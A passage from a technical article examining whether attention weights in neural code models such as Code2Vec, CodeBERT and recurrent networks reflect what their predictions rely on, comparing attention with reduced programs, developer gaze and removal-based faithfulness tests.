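A random ranking scores 0 on average and a perfect one scores 1. When both sets have $k$ tokens, the score is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two people who label the same items.

| Model | Observed overlap | Expected by chance | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code2Vec | 64% | 38% | 0.42 |
| Code2Seq | 73% | 39% | 0.55 |

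Code2Vec's attention agrees with the reduced program more than chance would explain. The reduced program retains 29 of 76 tokens, so a random selection of 29 would share about 11 with it, give or take two. Code2Vec's attention shared 18 or 19, which is less than half of the way from the random overlap to a perfect match. Both "a large overlap" and "poorly" are therefore too strong as descriptions of this result.

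The corrected figures are estimated from averages, and they depend on which tokens were included in the published percentages. Rabin and colleagues give the reduction as a share of the tokens SIVAND was allowed to remove. If those tokens excluded the six in a minimal method, `void f(){}`, the reduced programs were longer than assumed here. The chance level would then be about 43% for Code2Vec and 44% for Code2Seq, and the corrected agreement would fall to 0.37 and 0.51.

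The overlap expected by chance also depends on the reducer. One method that Rabin and colleagues reduced in 2022 sets a configuration property and then calls `Main.main(args)`. It has 30 tokens, counting each string as one. Delta debugging kept 18 of them, in `void f(String[]args){("");(args);}`, while the tree-based search kept eight, in `void f(String args) { }`. A random selection of the method's tokens would have an expected overlap of 60% with the first result and 27% with the second, even though the model and the program are the same. Overlap figures from different reducers are therefore not comparable unless they are corrected for chance.

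### Tokens the search was not allowed to delete

The Transformer has the highest overlap, but this result is the hardest to interpret because SIVAND had to keep every occurrence of every variable in the variable-misuse task. These tokens are in the reduced program whether or not the prediction depends on them.

Suppose a function has 82 tokens, of which 30 are occurrences of variables. The search deletes what it can and retains those 30 and five others. If the model's attention favors variables, the top 35 attention tokens might be the same 30 variables and five tokens that the search deleted. The overlap is then 30/35, or 86%, almost exactly the Transformer's average, yet the top attention tokens include none of the five that the search could have deleted but retained.

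The real functions were probably not very different. Across all four models, the reductions for correct predictions removed 62.9% of tokens on average. The naming models removed about 62%, so the misuse models must have removed about 64%. That was about 92% of the tokens SIVAND was allowed to delete, so only about 70% of all tokens were removable. In an average function of 82 tokens, about 25 were variables that had to stay, and the Transformer's reductions kept about six others.

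On this estimate, ranking all variables first and everything else at random would give an overlap of about 83% without using the model. The Transformer's attention reached 86%. The estimate assumes that the naming percentages count all tokens and that the four models have equal weight in the average, so the three-point difference could easily disappear or double. Even so, the Transformer's 86% is weaker evidence than Code2Vec's 64% that attention shows what a model relies on.

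Variables could also explain why so many of the functions without a bug matched completely. In some functions, the search deleted everything except the variables, so any ranking that puts variables first gives a complete match.

The naming task has a milder version of the problem. The reduced program had to be valid Java, so it always contained a return type, a method name, parentheses and braces. These account for about six of the 29 retained tokens.

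### Positions or strings

A program often contains the same token several times, and the overlap depends on whether the repeats count separately. The eight-token result `void f(String args) { }` keeps the `args` from the method's parameter list. A ranking might instead select the `args` in the call `Main.main(args)`. The two match as strings but not by position. Brackets and semicolons are especially likely to match as strings, since almost any selection contains one.

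Counting distinct strings would also reduce the effect of the variables. If the 30 occurrences in the hypothetical function belonged to six variables, and the other five retained tokens were all different, the reduced program would have 11 distinct strings. Attention to the variables alone would then give an overlap of 6/11, or 55%, instead of 86%.

Rabin and colleagues define $A$ and $R$ as sets of tokens, which could mean that tokens match by position or by label. They published their code and data, and the project's page on the software index Ecosyste.ms, *sivand*, describes the fields in the data files. For each program, the files list the top-ranked nodes of the syntax tree, all nodes in the reduced program, and the nodes that the two lists share. The overlap field has "tokens" in its name, but its description is the percentage of common nodes. The descriptions don't specify whether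 nodes match by position or by label either.

The files show that, at least for Code2Vec and Code2Seq, the percentages in the table are shares of nodes rather than program tokens. This makes the chance levels above less certain, because $k$ and $n$ should also count nodes. If the lists include inner nodes and match them by label, some of the overlap is trivial. Nearly every Java method has a name expression, so finding one in both lists reveals little about the prediction. The files also contain the original and reduced versions of each program, so anyone could calculate a chance level for each program instead of relying on averages.

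### How to report overlap more informatively

Besides giving the chance level, a report should leave out the tokens that the search had to keep. If $F$ is the set of these tokens and $f$ their number, one takes the $k-f$ highest-scoring tokens outside $F$ and calls them $A'$:

$$\text{overlap}_{\text{free}}=\frac{|A'\cap (R\setminus F)|}{k-f},\qquad \text{chance}=\frac{k-f}{n-f}$$

In the hypothetical function, this compares the five tokens selected by attention with the five that the search could have removed but kept. The overlap falls from 86% to zero, while the overlap expected by chance is 5/52, or about 10%.

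Using only one value of $k$ also hides differences between rankings. For example, two rankings of a program with 29 retained tokens could each have 18 of them in the top 29, with the first placing them at 1 to 18 and the second at 12 to 29. Both have an overlap of 62%, but the top ten tokens of the first are all retained, while the top ten of the second include none. The first ranking is far better for someone who wants to prune heavily or show a developer only a few tokens. A report could give the share of retained tokens in the top 10%, 20% and 50% of the ranking, which for a random ranking would average 10%, 20% and 50%.

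One can also avoid choosing a $k$ by comparing scores in pairs. With $s_i$ for the attention score of token $i$ and $D$ for the set of deleted tokens, the share of pairs in which the retained token scores higher is

$$\frac{1}{|R|\,|D|}\sum_{i\in R}\sum_{j\in D}\mathbf{1}[s_i>s_j]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If there are no ties, a random ranking averages 0.5, and a ranking with every retained token above every deleted one scores 1. Forced tokens should be left out here too.

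Random selection is easy to beat, so the most useful addition would be a comparison with another ranking that doesn't use the model's attention. One candidate is SlimCode's fixed order, which puts names in the signature first and symbols near the end. Another is token frequency, which would be a real alternative because Zhang and colleagues found that the tokens with high attention in CodeBERT are not the common ones. If ranking identifiers first also gave an overlap of 64% with Code2Vec's reduced programs, the attention scores would have added nothing.

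Comparing the retained tokens with those from a second reducer would show how much overlap to expect. In 2022, Rabin and colleagues listed the tokens that appeared in at least half of the reduced programs for each method name. For `onCreate` and Code2Vec, delta debugging gave `void`, `savedInstanceState`, `Bundle`, `onCreate` and `if`, while the tree-based search gave `void`, `savedInstanceState`, `super` and `onCreate`. Several different reduced programs can preserve the same prediction, and no ranking can match all of them. If two reducers agree on 70% of tokens, an attention ranking with an overlap of 70% matches about as well as it can.

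### Comparing model attention with developers' gaze

Other researchers have compared attention with where programmers look. This comparison helps show whether a developer would find a ranking sensible, but it doesn't measure overlap with retained tokens. As the `onCreate` example showed, a model can make the same prediction on a reduced program that lacks the names a programmer would look at first.

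Huber and colleagues recorded 98 sessions in which 27 developers tried to repair 16 faulty Java programs. The editor blurred all the code except a few tokens around the cursor, so the time a token was visible served as a measure of attention. The average rank correlation between a model's attention and a developer's was 0.44 for Recoder and 0.35 for SequenceR, compared with 0.56 between two developers. These averages leave out pairs whose correlation was not statistically significant, which probably makes all three too high. Developers, unlike either model, gave operators attention out of proportion to their share of the code. In this small test, Recoder's closer match to the developers didn't make it better at repair. It repaired five of the programs, and SequenceR repaired six.

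Paltenghi and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 25 developers as they answered questions about Python, C++ and C# code. They compared the eye-tracking data with the attention of three language models of 6 to 16 billion parameters, much larger than the models in the overlap experiment. To reduce the position effect in left-to-right models, they averaged each token's attention weights only over the positions after it. The highest correlation was 0.23, for the 16-billion-parameter CodeGen.

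*Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?* (Li, McMillan and colleagues, 2024) used a different measure of what matters to a model and found no such agreement. The study compared the gaze of 27 programmers summarizing Java methods with SHAP scores, which come from masking tokens in many combinations and measuring how the output changes. It tested six models, including GPT-4 and Code Llama, on 68 methods. For any pairing of a model with a measure of gaze, the correlation was statistically significant for at most 22% of the methods, and among those it averaged between −0.33 and 0.01. The models agreed much more with one another, with significant correlations for 85% of methods and averages between 0.55 and 0.76. Models did not write better summaries of the methods on which they agreed more with people.

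The results may differ because of the task as well as the measure. Li and colleagues also left out brackets and semicolons, which removes an easy source of agreement. Huber and colleagues note that neither developers nor Recoder need to focus on curly brackets, because developers get the same information from indentation and Recoder gets it from the syntax tree. If brackets score low for both, the correlation rises even when the two don't agree on the rest of the code.

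*Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers* (2023) studied how six models focus on task descriptions, rather than code, when they generate programs. Li and colleagues report that the models' focus consistently differed from that of programmers, whether measured by attention weights or by changing the input.

Some researchers now train models to attend more like people. Su and McMillan (2026), in *Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code*, reject the idea that networks naturally attend to code the way people do. They trained a model of about 350 million parameters with an added penalty when its attention to a word differed from the share of time programmers had spent looking at it. On three eye-tracking datasets, the model's correlation with human gaze was 16% to 467% higher than that of an earlier predictor. *EyeLayer* (2026) uses gaze data to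 train a model that summarizes code. Such a model's attention ranking may look sensible to a developer only because the model was trained to match where people look.

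## Testing whether the top-ranked tokens drive the output

A ranking can agree with a reduced program, or with where programmers look, without showing what the model's output depends on. Testing that requires changing the input and seeing what happens to the output. In *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text models, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) call an explanation plausible if people agree with it and faithful if the selected words influenced the prediction. The gaze comparisons measure plausibility, while removal tests try to measure faithfulness.

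### Four scores

Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that a model gives to its predicted class $j$ on input $x$, and let $r$ be the tokens that a ranking selects. DeYoung and colleagues run the model once without these tokens and once on these tokens alone:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)_j-m(x\setminus r)_j\qquad\qquad \text{sufficiency}=m(x)_j-m(r)_j$$

Comprehensiveness is high if the model becomes much less confident without the selected tokens. A low sufficiency score is good because it means the selected tokens alone nearly restore the original probability. The two scores measure how necessary and how sufficient the tokens are, in the senses defined at the start. A prediction-preserving reduction tests only sufficiency. Code2Vec's probability for `onCreate` fell from 1.0 to 0.79, so the reduced program has a sufficiency score of 0.21. The search did not need to run the model on the deleted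 tokens alone, so it provides no comprehensiveness score.

For models that write text, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use two other scores. The top-k drop resembles comprehensiveness but uses logarithms, since the probability of a whole output text is a product of many numbers and usually tiny. If the model wrote $Y$ in response to input $X$, and $A_k$ is the set of the $k$ highest-ranked tokens,

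$$\text{top-}k\text{ drop}=\log p(Y\mid X)-\log p(Y\mid X\setminus A_k)$$

The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, tests the whole ranking instead of its top end. One removes $m$ random selections of tokens and records the probability of $Y$ each time. The attention scores $s_i$ supply a prediction for every trial, namely the sum of the scores of the tokens $K_a$ that are still there in trial $a$. The LDS is the rank correlation $\rho$ between the predictions and the measured probabilities:

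$$\text{LDS}=\rho\Big(\big\{p(Y\mid K_a)\big\}_{a=1}^{m},\ \Big\{\sum_{i\in K_a}s_i\Big\}_{a=1}^{m}\Big)$$

Suppose a model reads only three tokens, `return`, `items` and `size`, and predicts the name `countItems`. Its attention scores are 0.45 for `size`, 0.35 for `return` and 0.20 for `items`.

| Tokens left in the input | Probability of `countItems` | Sum of attention scores |
|---|---|---|
| all three | 0.90 | 1.00 |
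| `items`, `size` | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| `return`, `items` | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| `items` | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| `return`, `size` | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| `size` | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| `return` | 0.10 | 0.35 |

With $k=1$, attention selects `size`. Its comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, its sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50, and the top-1 drop is ln(0.90/0.60) = 0.41. The token `items`, which has the lowest attention score, would have done better on all three, with 0.45, 0.35 and 0.69. Over the six partial inputs, the LDS of the attention scores is 0.37. Scores of 0.55 for `items`, 0.40 for `size` and 0.05 for `return` would rank the six inputs correctly, giving an LDS of 1.

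Removal tests have a blind spot when an input contains the same evidence twice. In the invented model with three rules, `onCreate` and `setContentView` both have a comprehensiveness of 0 and a sufficiency of 0, although the model relies only on `onCreate`. (Removal also produces inputs that may be unlike anything in the training data, which is a separate problem.)

### Swapping the weights in recurrent networks

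The best-known tests of attention date from 2019 and used recurrent networks, which process a text word by word. In the main design, one network processes the text forwards and another backwards, so the vector at each position can contain information from every word. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a classifier uses the average to make the prediction. This gives one list of weights per input, with no heads or layers to combine.

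Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared these weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the change in the output when they left the word out, and the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the word's input. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The table shows averages for four of their tasks. Where a task has two numbers, there is one for each class.

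| Task | Attention and gradient, recurrent network | Attention and leaving words out, recurrent network | Attention and gradient, simple network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative film review | 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball post | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Type of anemia in a hospital report | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.42, 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Question about a news article | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

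A τ of 0.37 means that the two rankings agree on about 68% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that irrelevant words could lower τ, since long texts contain many of them and their order hardly matters. But the same noise should also affect the agreement between the gradient and leaving words out, which was higher by more than 0.2 on average. The right-hand column shows that attention agreed much better with the gradient in the simple network, where each word's vector depends on that word alone. The low agreement therefore seems to come from the mixing of information between words before the attention layer.

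Jain and Wallace then kept the network's vectors and changed only the weights. They shuffled the weights 100 times for each input and recorded the median change in the output, which was often small even where one word had received most of the attention. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the output within 0.01 of its original value (0.05 for question answering). The weights they found were often almost as different as they could be. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasized "waste", while another set emphasized "was" and gave the same output of 0.01 (a confident "negative"). Jain and Wallace concluded that highlighting "waste" as the reason for the prediction is misleading.

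The one clear exception was when the network classified a hospital report as describing a patient with diabetes. Changing the attention weights then usually did change the answer. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words are near-certain signs of the diagnosis, so the network needs to attend to them.

### The reply, and a test on the attention layer itself

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but disputed the experiment that swapped the attention weights. A trained network computes these weights with parameters it learned together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace instead searched for new weights separately for each input, without using those parameters, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce them. The search also had a lot of freedom, since a film review of 179 words has 179 weights to adjust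 and they determine only one number. On this view, attention offers one explanation of a prediction, and the existence of others doesn't refute it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed several checks. The first was to set all the attention weights equal and retrain the network. On two news tasks the F1 score barely fell, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934, so changing the weights there could hardly have mattered. On the diabetes task it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also trained the same network from eight random starting points. For reports without diabetes, the weights varied a lot between these runs, which makes the differences that Jain and Wallace found less surprising. It also means that retraining a model can change how its tokens rank.

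In another check, they passed fixed attention weights to a simple network that processes each word on its own. Weights that mark informative words should help this network too. For comparison, they trained an adversarial model to make nearly the same predictions as the original model, but with attention weights as different as possible. The table shows the simple network's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
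|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple network more than the weights it learned for itself. The adversarial weights did as well as the original ones only on the anemia task, and on film reviews they were worse than no weighting at all. So the original weights were not arbitrary. The test shows that they pick out informative words, which are the words to keep when pruning. It doesn't show whether the recurrent network relied on those words, so it is weaker evidence for explaining a prediction.

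In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) ran a removal test that avoids the argument about artificial weights. They set some of the attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to one, and checked whether the model's decision changed. Zeroing a weight removes a vector at the attention layer rather than a word from the input, so the method tests only whether attention ranks that layer's inputs correctly. They used four text datasets, each with five or ten classes.

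In the first experiment, most models attended over ten or fewer sentence vectors. Removing the most attended vector usually affected the output more than removing a random one. In 8% to 12% of texts, depending on the collection, only removing the most attended vector changed the decision, but in 84% to 90% of texts neither removal changed it. Serrano and Smith suggest that several sentences often carry enough evidence for the same class.

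They then removed vectors in order of attention until the decision changed, and repeated this with other orders. The attention order usually needed fewer removals than a random order. Ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight worked even better. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. Many decisions changed only after most of the vectors were removed, especially when a recurrent network had read hundreds of words.

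The amount of mixing mattered here too. Decisions changed much sooner with an encoder that combined each word only with its near neighbors, and sooner still with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention also generally ranked the vectors at least as well as the gradient did. These findings agree with Jain and Wallace's results for the simple network. Because they come from a different test, they make mixing a convincing explanation.

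### Which findings apply to Transformers

The swapped-weight experiment is the hardest to carry over to CodeBERT. Jain and Wallace exchanged the attention weights while holding the vectors fixed. An experimenter can't do that in CodeBERT, which has 144 tables of attention weights, because changing the weights in one layer changes the vectors that reach the next. Jain and Wallace limited their conclusions to recurrent networks, and Serrano and Smith warned that self-attention and multiple heads could behave differently.

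The finding about mixing should carry over to Transformers, because they mix information between positions in every layer. It also fits Abnar and Zuidema's result that raw attention weights matched removal effects much less well in the last layer than in the first. The correlations measured in 2019 don't apply to CodeBERT or to larger models.

Code2Vec computes each path's vector from that path alone and has a single attention layer, so it is closer to the simple network than to a recurrent network or a Transformer. Its attention weights should therefore be a better guide to the importance of paths than CodeBERT's are to the importance of tokens. But converting path weights into token scores can lose this advantage.

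Averaged attention weights can be nearly the same whether or not a model follows an instruction. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined instructions that forbid a language model to use a particular word. In cases where the model was otherwise very likely to say the word, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average weight of 0.011 when the model failed to comply and 0.012 when it complied. "Do not" received 0.006 either way. These weights were averaged over heads, which could have hidden a difference in a few important ones.

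Researchers have not settled whether attention shows what a model relies on. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites work arguing that the answer depends heavily on the task. *Order in the Court* (2021) mentions a more practical objection from Bastings and Filippova, who asked why it matters whether attention is faithful when other measures of importance already exist. One answer is that the model computes attention weights anyway, whereas a gradient requires a backward pass and leaving out words requires a separate run for each word.

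### Learning which heads to count

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used removal tests to find out which attention heads are informative. Their method, AT2, gives each head its own coefficient. Let $a_i^{(\ell,h)}$ be the attention that input token $i$ receives in head $h$ of layer $\ell$, averaged over the tokens of the output. The token's score is

$$s_i=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\theta_{\ell h}\,a_i^{(\ell,h)}$$

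If all the coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$ are equal, this is the plain average over layers and heads that DietCode uses. In the earlier example with two heads, coefficients of 0 and 1 would give the second head's ranking alone. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so AT2 has to learn 1,024 coefficients for it.

Training proceeds as follows:

1. Take 2,000 examples, each with an input and the text that the model wrote in response.
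2. For each example, make 32 random removals. Every token has a one-in-two chance of staying.
3. Record the probability of the original response after each removal.
4. Adjust the coefficients so that the summed scores of the remaining tokens correlate as closely as possible with these probabilities, after a logit transformation that stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line.

An attention mask removes the chosen tokens by making the model ignore them in all layers and heads, without deleting any text. The coefficients start out equal, so training begins from the plain average and moves away from it only as far as the removal results support. The whole procedure takes about as much computation as running the model 64,000 times, but it is needed only once per model.

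The heads differ widely in what they attend to. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini's input was a report of a football game, and its answer was that a kicker's shortest field goal was 21 yards. One head attended to the three distances, 27, 21 and 25, while two others attended to apparently unrelated parts of the report. Heads with large coefficients were mostly in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread over all layers in the other two models. A fixed rule such as "use the last layer" is therefore unlikely to suit every model.

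Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on two kinds of task. In the first, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini answered questions about passages or summarized news articles, and AT2 scored the parts of the text they had been given. In the second, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, a small model trained to reason using a larger model's outputs, wrote out its reasoning before answering, and AT2 scored that reasoning as well. They used 400 examples from each of six datasets. They compared AT2 with plain averaging, gradients, and a method that fits a separate set of scores for each new example using 32 to 256 removals.

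AT2 had a higher top-5 drop and LDS than both plain averaging and gradients. It matched the separate fits that used many removals, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where plain averaging did poorly. It worked about as well when trained on a general dataset as when trained on examples from the task itself. The coefficients learned for single tokens also worked for whole sentences. Scoring a new example took less than half the time of one run of the model, even when AT2 had to recompute the attention weights.

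The LDS comparison somewhat favors AT2, because the LDS measures how well a method predicts the effects of random removals, which is what AT2 was trained to do. The top-5 drop is a fairer test, since it removes only the highest-ranked tokens, all together. AT2's success there is strong evidence that attention weights contain useful information about the effects of removal. But AT2 had to learn from the removals which heads to use, because the weights alone don't show this. Averaging the heads without that information worked for some models and failed for others.

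Pruning with AT2 also improved answers. Each question in the HotpotQA dataset comes with several short passages, only two of which are needed to answer it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored the passages with AT2, kept only the highest-scoring ones and had the model answer again. Across 4,000 questions, the answers were better than with all passages, and better than after pruning by plain averaging or by a separate fit with 32 removals. The scoring adds little computation, but the model has to answer twice.

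All of these tests used ordinary text. Source code has far more punctuation and repeats names more often, so the coefficients and the method's success may not carry over to it.

### High attention and costly deletions in code

The table combines results from two earlier studies for Java code search with CodeBERT. Zhang and colleagues measured which tokens and statements receive high attention in CodeBERT. Before designing SlimCode, Wang and colleagues deleted one category of token at a time and measured how much worse the models performed. The losses are percentages of the MRR on full code.

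| Deleted tokens | Attention in CodeBERT | Share of all tokens | Loss of MRR | Loss per tenth of the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method signature | highest of all statement types | 16.0% | 12.7% | 7.9% |
| Identifiers | from high (`File`, `read`) to very low (`coverage`) | 15.5% | 12.5% | 8.1% |
| Control structures | low | 11.9% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Method calls | fairly high | 37.5% | 8.2% | 2.2% |
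| Symbols | high for `}` and `;` | 51.4% | 2.8% | 0.6% |
| Random tokens | | 10.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Random tokens | | 50.0% | 17.8% | 3.6% |

The results for signatures and control structures fit the idea that attention shows what matters. Deleting signatures, which receive the most attention, reduced performance more than twice as much as deleting a similar number of random tokens. Deleting control structures reduced it slightly less than random deletion did. Symbols fit the idea least well. Deleting all brackets, separators and operators lowered CodeBERT's performance by only 2.8%, compared with 17.8% for deleting about as many random tokens. CodeT5's performance fell by 2.7% without symbols and 8.8% without identifiers.

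The contrast was greater in summarization. Removing signatures, which made up 11% of the tokens, lowered BLEU-4 by 14.6% for CodeBERT and 18.9% for CodeT5. Removing any other category lowered it by no more than 5% for either model, and removing all symbols lowered it by less than 1%. The large effect of signatures is not surprising, because summaries often repeat words from the method's name.

Some of the comparison is rough. Zhang and colleagues noted the high attention on `}` and `;` in a heat map of one function, `readFile`, but didn't give an average for symbols as a group. Wang and colleagues deleted whole signatures, so the loss could come entirely from removing the method's name and parameters. In that case, the high attention on modifiers would be another mismatch. The categories also overlap, since the name of a variable inside a method call belongs to two of them.

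A more basic limitation is that Wang and colleagues deleted the tokens from the training data as well as the test data. The model that lost only 2.8% had learned during fine-tuning to search without symbols. This shows that the task hardly requires symbols, but a model fine-tuned on full code might still rely on them. In the LeanCode experiments, the MRR of a CodeBERT fine-tuned on full code fell by 18% when SlimCode deleted half the tokens, mostly low-priority ones such as symbols.

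The attention scores also came from CodeBERT before fine-tuning, while the losses came from fine-tuned models. Both are averages, so neither study would show it if a closing bracket decided a few predictions but had no effect on most. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that high attention on symbols means the model relies on them, but it doesn't test any ranking on individual predictions.

### Bugs in the least-attended statements

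Another approach is to change the tokens at the bottom of the ranking. If a model hardly relies on them, it should fail to notice when something is wrong there. Ibrahimzada, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs*, built a tool on this idea. BugFarm averages a code model's attention over all heads and layers and finds the 10% of tokens that receive the least. It then looks for the statements with the largest share of such tokens. (The printed algorithm sorts these shares in ascending order, which would select the opposite statements. This is presumably a slip in the description.)

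BugFarm asks GPT-3.5 to insert bugs by changing only the selected statements. It discards a bug if the changed statements are no longer among the least attended. Ibrahimzada and colleagues ran the tool on 15 Java projects and used the projects' own tests to confirm that most of the bugs broke the program.

They compared these bugs with bugs from two other generators, LEAM and μBERT. LEAM learned from real bugs how to change code, and μBERT masks tokens and uses CodeBERT to replace them with different ones. The bug detectors in the table are three code models that they fine-tuned on bugs from one generator and tested on bugs from the others. NatGen is a further-trained version of CodeT5.

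| Detector | Fine-tuned on | BugFarm bugs missed | Other generator's bugs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | LEAM | 58.5% | 41.7% (μBERT) |
| CodeT5 | LEAM | 51.7% | 37.3% (μBERT) |
| NatGen | LEAM | 55.2% | 40.4% (μBERT) |
| CodeBERT | μBERT | 50.7% | 43.9% (LEAM) |
| CodeT5 | μBERT | 40.8% | 39.5% (LEAM) |
| NatGen | μBERT | 40.8% | 38.7% (LEAM) |

The detectors missed BugFarm's bugs more often in every row, by 14 to 17 percentage points after training on LEAM but by only 1 to 7 after training on μBERT. BugFarm also changed more statements per bug, which should have made its bugs easier to notice. Detectors fine-tuned on real bugs missed BugFarm's bugs most often, but those results are weak evidence because the detectors' accuracy was only 49% to 58%.

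BugFarm's bugs differ from the others in more than their location, which weakens this evidence. A large language model wrote them, and its code may look more natural than a token that CodeBERT filled in. The evidence lacks a comparison in which GPT-3.5 inserts bugs into the most-attended statements of the same methods. If detectors found those bugs much more often, location would be the likely reason. The large difference between the two training sets suggests that the style of the bugs matters at least as much as their location.

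A repair test has the same problem. An automatic repair tool fixed 28% to 29% of BugFarm's bugs, 36% of LEAM's and 49% of μBERT's. But 87% to 94% of the other generators' bugs involved a single statement, compared with 46% to 63% of BugFarm's. Most of the other generators' bugs also changed conditions, for which the repair tool has special templates. Zhang and colleagues report that conditions receive little attention in CodeBERT, so it is unclear whether these bugs were in high-attention code.

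### What a direct test on code requires

Tools for programmers continue to treat attention as influence. Esmaeili (2026), in *TokenScope*, presents a program that displays a language model's attention while it writes code. For each token $i$ among $N$ generated tokens, it calculates the "attention mass" in each head,

$$AM_h(i)=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=i+1}^{N}A_h(j,i)$$

where $A_h(j,i)$ is the weight from a later token $j$. The description interprets this as the token's continuing influence on later decisions, but gives no removal test to support that. The formula also favors early tokens, like other uncorrected scores from left-to-right models. TokenScope does let a user replace a token and have the model continue from there, which is a better way to find out whether the token had any influence.

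According to Anand and colleagues, a 2019 study by Bui and others ranked input tokens by an attention-based score and examined how the high-ranked ones affected the output. A direct test on a model such as CodeBERT would use a version fine-tuned on full programs, both to get the attention weights and to run the test. One would remove the top-ranked tokens from each test program and compare the change in the output with the change from removing the same number of random tokens. Repeating the test with the same number of tokens chosen by SlimCode's fixed order would show whether attention adds anything to knowing a token's type.

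The same experiment could include AT2. It would have only 144 coefficients to learn for CodeBERT, and the training runs would take far less computation than with Llama-3.1-8B. If the coefficients were nearly equal, DietCode's plain average would be justified. If a few heads had much larger coefficients than the rest, the high attention on `}` and `;` might come from heads that have little effect on the answer.

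## What a reduced program shows about reliance

Code2Vec predicts `onCreate` for the fragment `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}`, just as it does for the full method. Rabin and colleagues conclude that the model has learned the shortcut of looking for the name in the method's body. The reduction shows only that the fragment is sufficient for this prediction, but the conclusion is about the full method, which also contains `Bundle`, `super` and `setContentView`.

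Using the fragment to infer what the model relies on in the full method requires two assumptions that can be wrong. The first is that nothing else in the method could have produced the answer, and the second is that the model handles a fragment the same way as a complete program.

### Redundant evidence

Suppose a model returns `emptyCart` whenever its input contains `cart`, and it receives `cart.clear(); cart = null;`. Delta debugging tests the first half, finds the prediction unchanged, and ends with the first `cart`. If it tested the second half first, it would end with the second `cart`. Both results are 1-minimal, but they share no token positions.

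Suppose the model's attention score is 0.30 for the first `cart` and 0.35 for the second. The overlap by position is then 0% with one search order and 100% with the other, even though the model, the program and the ranking are the same.

This also happens with real models. In *Extracting Label-specific Key Input Features for Neural Code Intelligence Models*, Rabin (2022) reduced the method that sets a configuration property and calls `Main.main(args)`. Code2Seq predicted `main` for all three results:

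| Unit of deletion | Reduced program |
|---|---|
| Character | `d f(Sg[]r){y(C,"");Main(ar);}` |
| Token | `void f(String[]args){("");(args);}` |
| Tree node | `void f(String args) { }` |

The three reductions have no name in common except the placeholder `f`. Rabin treats them as additional explanations of one prediction. But readers would think the model responds to `Main` if they saw only the first, and to the parameter if they saw only the last. The full method contains both, and the reductions don't show which of them the model used.

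*WheaCha* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021) gives an example in which a reduced program is clearly the wrong explanation. A model called seq-GNN correctly named a method `addItem`, and it predicted the same name from the single statement `log("Add item;");`. Deleting that statement from the full method hardly changed the probabilities of the model's top five predictions. The expression `mItems.add();` was also enough on its own for the model to predict `addItem`, and deleting it from the full method changed the prediction to `retQueue`.

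Wang and colleagues therefore look for the shortest set of tokens that is both sufficient and necessary. They criticize SIVAND for testing only sufficiency, and report that when they removed the tokens it found, the model's prediction for the rest of the program almost never changed. Their own explanations for four models, including Code2Vec and CodeBERT, were also short, with at most 15 tokens and often just a single variable name. So a few tokens can be both sufficient and necessary, but they may not be the ones SIVAND keeps.

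The stricter test can still select a token that the model ignores. In the invented model with three rules, the shortest set that passes both tests contains `onCreate` and `setContentView`, although `setContentView` has no effect in the full program.

### Deleted tokens can affect the output

A reduction keeps a deletion if the top prediction stays the same, even if that prediction's probability falls sharply. *Study of Distractors in Neural Models of Code* (Rabin, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) measured how often this happens. The study reduced 1,000 programs for each of seven models and looked for deletions that kept the prediction but changed its probability by at least 0.1. The table shows results for four of the models.

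| Model and task | Programs with such a deletion | Average rise | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, code search | 46.9% | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Code2Vec, method names | 65.2% | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Code2Seq, method names | 74.8% | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Transformer, variable misuse | 95.6% | 0.22 | 0.23 |

In one method, deleting `throw` and `new` lowered Code2Seq's probability for its prediction from 0.86 to 0.75. In another, deleting the variable `otherCast` and a dot raised the probability from 0.32 to 0.44.

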